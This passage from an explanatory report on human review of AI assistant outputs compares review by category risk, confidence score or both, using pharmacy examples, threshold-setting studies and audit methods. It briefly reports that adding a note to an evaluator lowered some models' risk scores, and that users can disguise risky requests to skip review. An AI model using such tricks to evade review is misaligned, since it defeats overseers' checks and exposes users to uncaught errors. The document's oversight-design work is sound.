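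When the number of staff is fixed, c should be the harm that the reviewer could have prevented by checking something else, because the organisation has already committed the wages. The organisation then ranks outputs by e × L × k and works down the list until review time runs out. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank by e × L × k per minute of review. This can miss the best selection, because a reviewer can't do half a review at the end of the day, but the loss is small when each review takes a small part of the day.

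### Why a combined rule can't do worse in principle

A combined rule groups outputs into cells, each containing outputs with the same category and score. With a budget of 500 reviews, it selects 500 outputs from the cells where review prevents the most harm on average. Any other policy that uses category, score or both to select 500 outputs can only replace some of these with outputs of equal or lower value. The combined rule therefore prevents at least as much harm on average. The argument also works without a budget, because the combined rule makes the choice with the lower expected loss in every cell. Yu and colleagues prove the budgeted version and show that each extra review is worth no more than the one before it.

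This proof assumes that the organisation knows e, L and k. A combined rule with bad estimates can do worse than a simpler policy. Any argument for ignoring the score therefore has to be practical, for example that the organisation can't estimate e well for each score, or that staff and auditors need a rule they can follow.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. An assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day in three categories, and the unit of harm is one routine error.

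| Category | Outputs | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Category risk per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 160 | 1 | 160 | 0.02 |
| Billing | 1,500 | 90 | 5 | 450 | 0.3 |
| Medication | 500 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 4 |

Without review, the errors cause 2,610 units of harm a day. Staff can review 500 outputs a day and catch 80 percent of the errors they see. If they picked outputs at random, they would avert about 104 units.

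Under a category-only policy, staff review all 500 medication outputs, which contain 40 errors. They catch 32 of these and avert 1,600 units. Under a score-only policy, they review the 500 outputs with the lowest scores, which contain 60 routine errors, 30 billing errors and 10 medication errors. This averts 0.8 × (60 × 1 + 30 × 5 + 10 × 50) = 568 units. The score-only reviewers correct 80 errors, more than twice as many as the category-only reviewers, so a manager who counted corrections would pick the policy that averts fewer units.

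The low-scoring outputs include few medication errors because this assistant is overconfident about medication whether its answers are right or wrong. But its wrong medication answers still tend to score lower than its right ones, so a combined rule can review the 300 lowest-scoring medication outputs, which contain 38 of the 40 medication errors. The other 200 reviews go to low-scoring billing outputs, which contain 40 errors. This averts 0.8 × (38 × 50 + 40 × 5) = 1,680 units.

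Now suppose that a medication error does only 5 units of harm, the same as a billing error.

| Policy | Errors that reviewers see | Harm averted if a medication error costs 50 | Harm averted if it costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 40 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Score only | 100 | 568 | 208 |
| Combined | 78 | 1,680 | 312 |

Of the two simple policies, review by category is better than review by score when a medication error does more than 7 times the harm of a routine one, and worse when it does less. An organisation therefore doesn't need a precise figure for harm to choose between them here. If it is confident that a medication error is at least 20 times as bad as a routine one, category is the better policy.

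In the original case, the combined rule is only 5 percent better than category-only. The gain comes entirely from reviewing 200 billing outputs instead of the 200 safest-looking medication outputs, which contain two errors. If a medication error did more than 100 units of harm, reviewing every medication output would be better. The combined rule also lets slightly more medication errors through, an average of 9.6 a day compared with 8, and some organisations would not accept that whatever the effect on total harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends capping the error rate separately for each critical kind of information, because a good average can hide a bad result on one of them.

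Catch rates and review times could also change the ranking. If reviewers still caught 80 percent of the other errors, their catch rate on medication errors would have to fall below about 11 percent for score-only to beat category-only. Review time matters more, because reviewing the 200 billing outputs would do more good per hour if medication answers took more than four times as long to check. A medication review averts 3.2 units on average, compared with 0.8 for a review of one of those billing outputs.

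### What a combined rule needs in practice

Yu and colleagues found that a more sophisticated rule can perform worse than a simple one. They trained a model to estimate the chance of error from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement between models and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its decisions led to a loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule using plain confidence. This is probably because the model had too few labelled errors to learn from. The training data covered 1,195 days with an error rate of 8.2 percent, or about 98 errors, and the high penalty for a miss meant that the estimates had to be accurate around 1 percent.

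The result depended on the underlying model. The six-signal estimate beat plain confidence on six of 12 other models. A much simpler correction using only the confidence and the predicted answer did about as well. This favours building a combined rule in small steps, for example by correcting the score for each category first, then adding other signals only if they improve results on fresh data.

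A combined rule can also give each group of inputs its own threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small language models, aiming to keep the error rate on answered questions at or below 10 percent. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded this limit in up to 47 percent of trials when the mix of question groups changed after they had set the threshold. On school science questions with an unchanged mix, it exceeded the limit in 9 to 11 percent of trials. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, two of the models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials.

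Separate thresholds lowered coverage from 85 to 48 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 70 to 48 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In a review policy, the items no longer covered would go to staff. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty using the model's own scores, so their groups differ from an organisation's categories. When they repeated the changed-mix test with groups based on a different model's scores, the single threshold still failed.

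Each extra threshold needs its own labelled examples. Salem and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 30, which is close to the minimum. An organisation needs 29 labelled outputs with no errors to show with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 10 percent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. With five categories and three score bands, it would need such a sample for each of the 15 cells, compared with five samples for a category-only policy.

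### When category routing wins

A category-only policy has the clearest advantage when harm differs widely between categories, as in the worked example. Estimates of harm are rough, but a rough estimate is enough to distinguish an error that can injure someone from one that wastes a minute. The harm from an error also stays the same when the company switches to a new AI model, whereas a 90 percent score may mean something different. The company would still have to measure the new model's error rates.

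Routing by category also works better when the model is confidently wrong in one area. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88 percent and average accuracy was 79 percent, but most models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The meaning of the READY agents' confidence similarly varied between verdicts. A single confidence threshold therefore sends too many answers to review in easy categories and too few in hard ones, where most of the errors are.

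Michael and colleagues also built a test in which models guess how long a person will live and state the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. On the hardest version, average confidence was 34 percent, while the true chance was under 10 percent. The five reasoning models were much less overconfident than the six chat models. All 11 are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better still. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents from six companies, 72 percent of wrong answers still had a stated confidence of at least 80. Under a revised marking scheme, the share was about half.

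Overconfidence can vary by language as well as by topic. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was wrong in 11 percent of its confidently worded answers in English and 18 percent in Mandarin. An organisation that saw this pattern in its own data could review more of its Mandarin answers without having to correct the score.

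Having too few labels is another good reason to rely on category, and a new service has none. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations without retraining it. Its error rate there was between 34 and 83 percent, but Chow's rule escalated only 8 to 36 percent of days because the model's confidence scores stayed high. A check for inputs unlike the training data flagged every day at every station, so everything went to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, and an organisation could get the same result by treating "new site" as a category. The cost comparison assumes perfect reviewers with unlimited time, however. With imperfect reviewers and fixed review rates, no policy was best in every case, and a model that needs review every day saves no work. Full review makes sense mainly as a way to collect labels until the organisation can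 set a better rule.

Users may be able to shape an output so that it gets a safe score. In Subramanian's test, adding a note to the evaluator worked on some models. Users have less control over a category such as "payments above £1,000", because they can't make the payment without the system seeing the amount.

Even without these problems, a fixed rule can sometimes match one that adapts to each item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide the work of reviewing scientific papers in *When Should Humans Step In?*. An AI assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and a person's judgement was available for only some of them. The best rule used human judgements on the same three aspects for every paper. It predicted the final review score almost as accurately as human judgements on all ten aspects did, with an average error within 0.013 points of theirs.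 Choosing aspects by disagreement or by importance alone did much worse.

Tan and colleagues explain that a human reviewer adds most on aspects that matter to the outcome and where the AI's scores don't track human judgement. If the AI always scores one point too high, subtracting a point fixes the error without a reviewer. Likewise, when a category has a high error rate, it makes sense to look for a simple correction before sending every item in it to staff. The evidence is indirect, because Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews.

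### When category routing loses

If every error does about the same harm, the category matters only through its error rate. If errors are also spread evenly across categories, the category doesn't matter at all. In the worked example, if the 290 errors were spread evenly over the 10,000 outputs, staff reviewing any category of 500 would see only 14 or 15 of them. If the 500 lowest-scoring outputs contained 100 errors, staff reviewing those instead would see about seven times as many.

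A category can also be too large to review. Suppose the assistant gave 5,000 medication answers a day, with 400 errors, and staff could still review only 500. Reviewing a random 500 would avert 1,600 units, as before, but now out of 20,000. Medication would still be the right category to review, but staff would have to choose answers within it, so even a mediocre score would help. If the score is useless within the category, the organisation can split the category into smaller ones, hire more reviewers or stop the assistant from giving some kinds of answer. A long queue also delays every answer in it, including the correct ones.

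### Routing before the AI answers

A category policy can send a question to a person without waiting for the AI's answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested routers that work this way and compared them with signals taken from the AI's answers. They gathered 3,957 questions from eight datasets, many of which involve judging AI behaviour, such as whether an assistant is deceiving its user or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They recruited 416 people and used the most common answer among three people as the human answer to each question. The routers chose between this answer and the AI's, so the people weren't checking the AI's work.

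People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all questions, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0 percent accuracy.

Routers based on confidence captured almost none of this gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–AI pairing. For each combination, they reported the router that did best on the test questions, which biases the results upward. Even so, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

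One of the question-only routers was GPT-5.4-mini with written rules, and the same model supplied the AI answers. It sent questions to the AI unless they fitted certain descriptions, such as a fact about a named person or place that a web search could settle, a conversation that might involve emotional manipulation, or a judgement that depends on culture. Averaged over the eight datasets, the router was 1.1 points less accurate than the AI alone and 3.3 points more accurate than people alone, and either difference could be due to chance. It was 15 points less accurate than a perfect router. Adding eight worked examples to the instructions hardly changed these results.

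This result is stronger evidence against guessed categories than against measured ones. Shi and colleagues based their rules on patterns from an earlier study of other tasks, and those patterns didn't hold for the new ones. Their data suggest that measuring the categories could have helped. On robot instructions that specified the objects and actions, people were right and Sonnet wrong in 49 cases, and the reverse happened in 17. Sending that whole group to people would have produced 32 more correct answers than leaving it to Sonnet. But this pattern was found in the same data used to calculate the gain, so it needs testing on new data.

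Another router used the internal activity of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, recorded after the model had read the question but before it answered. Shi and colleagues trained the router to predict whether people would do better than Qwen. The table compares this router with a confidence estimator that also read Qwen's reasoning and answer, pooling results over the 3,147 test questions.

| Policy | Share correct |
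|---|---|
| Qwen answers everything | 52.6 percent |
| People answer everything | 64.6 percent |
| Router that sees only the question | 65.0 percent |
| Router that uses confidence estimated from the full answer | 64.2 percent |
| Perfect router | 75.1 percent |

Seeing the answer gave no overall advantage. But the question-only router sent 95.8 percent of questions to people and got only 13 more answers correct than sending them all. It wouldn't help an organisation that can review only 5 percent of its outputs. None of these tests measured harm, so they don't show how a policy based on category risk would perform.

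A model can also state its confidence before it tries to answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that on trivia questions, confidence stated after solving was hardly better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand. On logic problems, Claude's confidence was much worse calibrated after solving than before. An organisation may therefore lose little by routing simple factual questions before the model answers them.

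Some useful signals appear only in the answer. In one of Shi and colleagues' datasets, the task is to identify which of several statements about a culture are true. Among cases where either people or Sonnet, but not both, were right, people were right in 96 of 119 when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true. Sonnet was right in 133 of 153 when it marked just one. A policy could send answers that mark more than one statement to people without using a confidence score.

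Combining signals helps less when they miss the same errors. On the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, about 59 percent of the AI mistakes that people could have corrected got past both the written-rules router and a router based on agreement between repeated answers. On the other five datasets, the two together missed only 3 or 4 percent. In 39 of the unsafe robot tasks that people got right, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so agreement between its answers gave no warning.

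### Errors in assigning the category

Software usually has to assign the category too, and it can make mistakes, so category routing may just replace one unreliable classifier with another. Shi and colleagues' written-rules router had this problem. When they added the worked examples to its instructions, it changed its decision on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. With one version of the instructions, it described the puzzles as mechanical work, which suited people, and with the other, it described the same puzzles as formal reasoning, which suited the AI.

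That distinction is hard for anyone to apply. It is much easier to judge whether a question mentions a medicine, and some categories need no classifier because the system already records the user's account type, the language setting or the action it is about to take. Recognising the topic is also a different task from answering correctly, so a model that is confidently wrong about a dose can still recognise that the question is about one. Its confidence score, however, comes from the same process that produced the error.

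The organisation can calculate how much the classifier's mistakes would reduce the harm averted. Suppose that in the worked example it finds 95 percent of the medication questions and wrongly labels 1 percent of the others as medication. The queue then contains 475 medication outputs and 95 others, which is 70 more than staff can review. If they review a random 500 of the 570, they avert about 1,340 units of harm instead of 1,600, which is still more than twice what the score-only policy averts. Most of the loss comes from the 95 false alarms, which take reviewers' time away from medication outputs.

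Users can also disguise a category, for example by asking about a dose "for a novel". The organisation can account for disguised and ambiguous outputs by weighting each category's risk by the probability that the output belongs to it. An output with a 10 percent chance of being about medication and a 90 percent chance of being routine has an expected harm of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 0.42 units. An average billing output has an expected harm of 0.3 units, so the possible medication output should be reviewed first.

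## Defining categories and measuring the risk of each

All these calculations assume that the organisation has a list of categories and knows the error rate and harm in each. An organisation that is just starting has neither. It may have only a few thousand labelled outputs, and every category needs its own share of them, so the list has to be short.

### Drawing up the list

Five properties of an input usually matter: its topic, the action the system will take, the user, the language, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. In the pharmacy, topics include doses, interactions between medicines, refunds and opening hours. The assistant might answer a question, pay a refund or renew a prescription. Whether staff can undo a mistake often depends on the action. For example, they can correct a refund the next day but not remove a tablet that a customer has swallowed.

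Combining all five properties produces too many categories. Five topics, three actions, three kinds of user, four languages and two levels of reversibility make 360 combinations, and 300 labels for each would come to 108,000. It is better to start with the distinctions that change the harm most, usually topic and action, and to add others only when the data show a need.

Some inputs fit two categories. For example, a parent might ask for a refund on cough syrup because a toddler was sick after two spoonfuls. The message is a refund request, but it also raises a question about a child's dose. A simple rule is to assign such inputs to the riskier category. Inputs that fit no category go into "other". Staff should review all of these at first, because they include the questions that nobody foresaw.

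### Weighing the harm

Staff can rarely say that preventing one wrong dose is worth 500 reviews, but they can compare one error with another. A manager could ask pharmacists how many wasted trips to a closed branch would be as bad as one wrong dose for a child. Their answers will differ, perhaps from 100 to 2,000. If the category would get the same review policy anywhere in that range, the pharmacists don't need to agree on a figure.

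The average harm of an error may depend almost entirely on a few serious cases. Suppose nine out of ten wrong doses are nearly harmless, with a harm weight equal to 10 reviews each, while the tenth has a weight of 5,000. The average is 509. A sample with 20 wrong doses has a 12 percent chance of including no serious ones, in which case the pharmacy would estimate the average at 10. Harm weights should therefore draw on incident records and expert judgement about what an error could do, as well as on the sampled errors.

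### Labelling a sample from each category

A random sample of all outputs contains few from the rare categories. If 2 percent of the pharmacy's questions are about interactions between medicines, only about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers will be about interactions. The pharmacy should instead draw a separate random sample from each category. To calculate an overall error rate, it then has to weight each category's error rate by that category's share of all questions.

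The number of people who label each output can depend on how much judgement the category requires. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at TikTok. For issues with clear rules, such as clickbait, one person labels each video and quality staff recheck a random sample. For sexually suggestive content, two people label each video independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

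Even experienced checkers disagree. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) warns that the auditors who check moderators' decisions also make subjective judgements. Labels can also be biased. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives the example of bullying, where the "correct" answer is itself a human judgement about whether a post breaks the rules. If labellers are harsher on posts in one dialect, the AI's measured error rate on those posts will be wrong. To detect such a bias, an organisation should compare labellers on borderline cases, because nearly everyone gets the obvious ones right.

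Labelling mistakes distort low error rates the most. If the assistant gets 1 percent of answers wrong and labellers mark 2 percent of its correct answers as wrong, the measured error rate is about 3 percent. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent error and a sample of the answers marked correct.

### Estimating an error rate from a small sample

When a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate at 95 percent confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or 1 percent for 300 outputs and 10 percent for 30.

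Small samples that do contain errors are just as uncertain. If 2 of the 20 answers about interactions are wrong, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. If the pharmacy ranked its categories by measured rate, the categories with the smallest samples would tend to land at the top and bottom of the list by chance.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards an average, and pulls small samples further than large ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) compares a group of three people with a group of 100, neither of which contains a positive case. Both have a measured rate of zero, but the larger group provides much better evidence that the true rate is low. If every rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for K positive cases in a sample of N is (K +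 1)/(N + 2). This gives 20 percent for the group of three and about 1 percent for the group of 100.

An organisation with several categories can do better, because the other categories suggest what a typical error rate is. The estimate becomes:

estimated error rate = (errors + m × average rate) / (labels + m)

Here m is the weight given to the average, measured in cases. If the average is 3 percent and m is 100, the estimate for interactions is (2 + 3)/(20 + 100), or 4.2 percent. With 30 errors in 300 answers, the measured rate is again 10 percent, but the estimate is about 8.3 percent because the larger sample counts for more.

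The choice of m depends on how much true error rates differ between categories. A value of 100 is right if the standard deviation of those rates is about 1.7 percentage points. If it is 3 points, m should be about 31, and the estimate for interactions rises to 5.7 percent. Using an average from similar categories also makes sense. O'Neill and Costello describe earlier work in which estimates for small groups use information from related groups. Questions about interactions are more like questions about doses than questions about opening hours. If the related categories average 6 percent and m stays at 100, the estimate for interactions is 6.7 percent.

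Shrinkage reduces the typical error across categories, but it can make an unusually dangerous category look ordinary. The pharmacy can guard against this by using the estimate to decide what to review first and a cautious upper limit to decide what to stop reviewing. For interactions, the estimate is 4.2 percent and the upper limit, calculated with the same assumptions, is about 7.5 percent. The 20 answers alone would give an upper limit of 28 percent.

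### Choosing a treatment

The pharmacy can now choose one of four treatments for each category: review every output, review those below the category's own score threshold, review a sample after release, or accept them all apart from a small audit. The figures below are invented and use an average of 3 percent and an m of 100. Reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, so reviewing an entire category is worthwhile if its risk is above 1.25 reviews per output.

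| Category | Errors in sample | Estimated error rate | Harm per error, in reviews | Category risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 12 of 300 | 3.8 percent | 500 | 18.8 | Review all |
| Interactions | 2 of 20 | 4.2 percent | 200 | 8.3 | Review all |
| Refunds | 15 of 300 | 4.5 percent | 10 | 0.45 | Review below a threshold |
| Delivery dates | 3 of 300 | 1.5 percent | 5 | 0.08 | Sample after release |
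| Opening hours | 0 of 300 | 0.8 percent | 1 | 0.01 | Accept, with a small audit |

Refunds have the highest estimated error rate but only the third-highest risk. The average refund isn't worth reviewing, but a refund with more than a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong is worth it, so a threshold helps if the score can identify those refunds. Delivery dates carry little risk, but couriers change their schedules, and reviewing a sample would show when the assistant's information had gone out of date.

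Extra labels are most useful where they could change how a category is treated. An opening-hours error costs no more than a review, so reviewing those answers is never worthwhile, and labels serve only to detect changes. For children's doses, the pharmacy would have to show an error rate below 0.25 percent before it could stop reviewing every answer. That would take about 1,200 correct answers in a row, presumably from a better assistant. Full review supplies many labels at no extra cost, but if reviewers catch only 80 percent of errors, a count of their corrections understates the error rate by a fifth.

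Splitting a category helps when errors are concentrated in one part of it. Suppose 12 of the 15 refund errors are among 60 orders that customers paid for partly with vouchers. The error rate is 20 percent for those orders and about 1 percent for the rest. The pharmacy should confirm this pattern on new cases, then review every voucher refund and only sample the others. Confirmation is needed because an analyst who tests 20 meaningless ways of splitting a category has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the usual 5 percent level.

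A high error rate in a narrow category may also mean that the rule is badly written. TikTok's rules on sexually suggestive content cover 17 narrower subjects, and Chen and colleagues found that asking the model about each one separately raised its accuracy from 60 to 71 percent. The same change slightly lowered accuracy on clickbait. The rules that the model still applied poorly were typically worded in abstract terms, and the researchers gave it longer definitions and more examples for those.

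Two categories with similar harm and the same treatment can usually be merged, and the combined sample will give a more precise estimate. Categories with very different harm should stay separate even if their error rates match. O'Neill and Costello warn that merging small groups improves average accuracy but can hide what is happening in the smallest ones. The pharmacy can apply one treatment to a merged category and record errors separately for each original category.

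### Setting a threshold for each category

The pharmacy has to choose a score threshold for a category such as refunds using a limited number of labelled cases. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Salem and colleagues use a version in which the organisation sets a maximum error rate among accepted outputs, say 10 percent, and a maximum chance of exceeding that rate, say 5 percent.

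The method tries a range of thresholds on the labelled cases. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the cases that the policy would accept and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which this upper limit is at most 10 percent. If a threshold would accept 100 labelled cases, it passes with 4 errors and fails with 5, because a true rate slightly above 10 percent could easily produce only 5 errors. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, although the policy can then accept fewer outputs. It requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and it covers only the average over all cases.

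To protect each group, Salem and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for it. With five groups and a 5 percent chance of failure in each, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 25 percent, so they divide the 5 percent among the groups, leaving 1 percent for each. A group with 100 accepted cases can then have at most 3 errors instead of 4, and a group with no errors needs 44 labelled cases instead of 29. If a group has too few labels, or an answer doesn't meet its group's threshold, the method tests the answer against a broader group's threshold.

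This kept two of the models within the error limit in all 500 trials, a result that is also consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.6 percent. However, the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. For an organisation with 10,000 outputs a day, that would mean 2,200 to 3,700 more reviews daily. On a harder set of questions, where two of the models got more than half of the answers wrong, no threshold qualified and those models answered nothing.

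Salem and colleagues then tested whether the improvement came from separate thresholds or from answering fewer questions. They made the single threshold stricter, so that both methods answered the same share of questions. The two performed almost equally well. For Qwen3-4B, the worst group exceeded the error limit in 1 percent of trials under either method. The single threshold had failed so often before mainly because it accepted too many answers.

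This result is weak evidence about categories based on topic, because the groups came from the model's own confidence scores and so contained no information that the score lacked. Topic can add information, since the same score may mean different things for refunds and doses. The comparison also favoured the single threshold, because Salem and colleagues took the right level of strictness for it from the method with separate thresholds. An organisation using only one threshold would have had to find that level itself.

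### Separate thresholds on different kinds of work

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds on groups that differ in content. They used Jev, one of the decision models in Subramanian's study, to judge which of two AI answers was better. When Jev's confidence was below a threshold, a stronger model, GPT-6, decided instead. The test pool contained 1,500 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6, and 350 from JudgeBench, where Jev was much less accurate.

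A simulation modelled an organisation that can label only some of its cases. Each of 2,000 trials used a random set of labelled pairs to choose a threshold, then tested that threshold on the remaining pairs. The goal was to stay within 2 percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy. One rule chose the most permissive threshold that met this goal on the labelled pairs. A more cautious rule required a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to be within 2 points. The simulation tested each rule with one threshold for all pairs and with a separate threshold for each benchmark. The table shows the results with 96 labelled pairs.

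| Rule | Thresholds | Trials that lost more than 2 points | Typical share sent to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss within 2 points | One | 44.0 percent | 6 percent |
| Measured loss within 2 points | Separate | 11.8 percent | 12 percent |
| Pessimistic estimate within 2 points | One | 5.2 percent | 32 percent |
| Pessimistic estimate within 2 points | Separate | 0.6 percent | 20 percent |

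Under the cautious rule, separate thresholds were safer and sent fewer pairs to GPT-6. A single threshold had to be strict enough for JudgeBench, so it escalated many RewardBench pairs that Jev would have judged correctly. So when categories really differ, separate thresholds don't always require more review. Under the less cautious rule, more labels didn't help a single threshold. It still failed in half of the trials with 384 labelled pairs, because the rule kept selecting thresholds that used up nearly all of the 2 points.

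The pessimistic estimate can understate the possible loss in small categories. When the labelled pairs show no difference in accuracy between the combined system and GPT-6, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But with no losses in 100 pairs, the true loss could still be up to about 3 points, which is more than the rule allows. An organisation should use a method that remains valid when the sample contains no errors, as Salem and colleagues do.

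Li and colleagues also ran the cautious rule live on two new sets of questions, using 100 labelled pairs from each to choose its threshold. On the remaining 570 pairs, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 percent while sending it 74 percent of the pairs. A general threshold of 0.9, chosen earlier on other data, would have sent 60 percent and lowered accuracy by only half a point. It would have stayed within 2 points on each set, so the new thresholds helped little here, but the organisation couldn't have known that without labels from the new work. These experiments escalated pairs to another AI, and human reviewers may find different cases difficult.

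TikTok's results show how much the best level of automation can vary within one company. Chen and colleagues use two thresholds for each issue. The model's label stands if the probability of a violation is very high or very low, and people label the videos in between. This saved 27 percent of human labour on sexually suggestive content, 52 percent on clickbait and 85 percent on inappropriate promotions, with overall label quality at least as good as that of human labelling. TikTok uses the labels to train its moderation models and to measure how common each issue is, not to remove videos directly.

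### Groups that a threshold treats badly

An organisation should also compare groups of people within each category. Jones and colleagues traced the uneven accuracy described above to confident errors. In one of their datasets, a model detects fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need treatment. A confidence threshold won't send these patients to a doctor if the model labels them healthy with high confidence.

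Jones and colleagues compared each threshold with a hypothetical policy that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The real thresholds gave the worst-off group lower accuracy than the random policy did. Accepting fewer answers improved accuracy in all groups when the models had been trained to have similar accuracy in every group before any threshold was applied. This training requires group labels, which an organisation may not have.

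O'Neill and Costello describe the opposite problem. Models often have less data on small groups and so less confidence in their answers about them, so a system that declines to answer below a confidence threshold may do so most often for those groups. In the widely used Adult dataset, they grouped people whose recorded characteristics were all the same. They found that 37 percent of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 percent of white people. A group may therefore get too little review because the model is wrongly confident about it, or too much because the model is unsure. Measuring error rates and escalation rates for each group would show which is happening.

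Review by category can cause similar unfairness. Suppose an organisation finds that 18 percent of its confident answers in Mandarin are wrong, as in the GPT-4o test described above, and sends them all to reviewers. Mandarin speakers then wait for a person while English speakers get an immediate reply, even though most of the delayed answers were correct. But if it reviewed both languages equally, Mandarin speakers would receive more wrong answers. In TikTok's tests on sexually suggestive content, the model wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of acceptable videos in the language group where it performed worst, against a comparison figure of 8.6 percent. Chen and colleagues say that a broader audit of such differences must precede any increase in the share of labels accepted automatically.

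Salem and colleagues make the same point about equal error limits. Under these limits, a group with a higher error rate will always get fewer automatic answers, so they advise monitoring the share of answers each group receives as well as its error rate. An organisation can also look for a category closer to the cause of the errors. If the Mandarin errors come mostly from translated medicine names, it could review answers that contain those names and release the rest without review. Where mistakes are easy to undo, reviewing answers after release avoids the delay. The lasting solution is to improve the model in Mandarin, and until then the organisation should keep measuring whether the extra review is necessary.

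Extra review can also make a group look riskier than it is. If staff review ten times as many outputs from one group as from another, they will find about ten times as many errors even if the error rates are the same. A manager who looks only at error counts could conclude that the first group needs even more review. Comparing error rates from random samples of each group avoids this mistake.

### Checking the outputs that nobody reviewed

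After launch, reviewers keep producing labels, but only for the outputs that the policy sends them. Errors in outputs accepted without review go unnoticed unless someone complains. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) defines it as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. For example, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant.

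The same problem occurs in many fields. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where the outcome is known only if a screener decides to pursue the case. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples in medical testing, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation.

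De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard statistical corrections often fail. These corrections typically give extra weight to the labelled cases that most resemble the unlabelled ones. If a policy never reviews confident answers about opening hours, there are no similar labelled cases to reweight. They suggest filling some of the gaps with the judgements of experts who consistently agree, but this would repeat any mistake the experts share.

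Most organisations that use AI have a simpler solution because they can check any output they choose. They can send a random sample of accepted outputs to people who label them as carefully as the original sample was labelled. In a 1 percent audit, each error found represents about 100 errors. If the pharmacy accepts 100,000 answers in a month, checks 1,000 and finds 8 errors, it probably let through about 800. Because the count is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,600.

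Audit rates can differ between categories as long as the errors found are weighted to account for the difference. Suppose the pharmacy audits 10 percent of 20,000 accepted delivery answers and finds 40 errors, then audits 1 percent of 80,000 other accepted answers and finds 4. Each delivery error found represents an estimated 10 errors, and each of the other errors represents 100, so the estimated total is 400 + 400 = 800 errors, or 0.8 percent of all accepted answers. Dividing the 44 errors found by the 2,800 answers checked would give about 1.6 percent, about twice the weighted estimate.

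Chen and colleagues report that TikTok checks automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels and uses successful appeals to correct its labels. Appeals and complaints are useful but can't replace a random audit, because someone whose video was wrongly removed has a reason to appeal, while viewers may never report a harmful video that stayed up. Using a second AI as the auditor is also risky. Chen and colleagues found that an additional model often gave a video the same label as the first, so agreement between them added little assurance.

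An audit can't recover every missing outcome. If a reviewer blocks a suspicious payment, the organisation may never learn whether it was legitimate. Where the potential harm is small, the organisation could let through a few of these payments, chosen at random, to find out. It shouldn't do the same with suspected wrong doses, because a second pharmacist can check the dose without exposing a patient to it.

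### Signs that the categories have stopped working

Errors in a category rated safe are a warning, but a single error is weak evidence. Suppose a category produces 1,000 answers a day, has an error rate of 0.5 percent and receives a 1 percent audit. Auditors check 10 answers a day and expect to find one error about every 20 days. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, they can expect to find about five errors in the next 10 days. A rule that raises an alarm at three errors in 10 days would catch this rise about 88 percent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in about 1 percent of 10-day periods when the rate is still 0.5 percent. Over those 10 days, the assistant would have given about 500 wrong answers. Auditing 10 percent of answers would provide the same evidence in one day, so it makes sense to audit more for a few days after any planned change.

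Auditors should also check whether each input was in the right category. People who learn that answers about opening hours skip review may disguise other requests as questions about opening hours. If auditors sample 1 percent of accepted answers and find 3 dose questions among the 1,000 they check, about 300 probably got through. A sudden increase in one category's share of traffic is another reason to check, although it can have an innocent cause such as a holiday.

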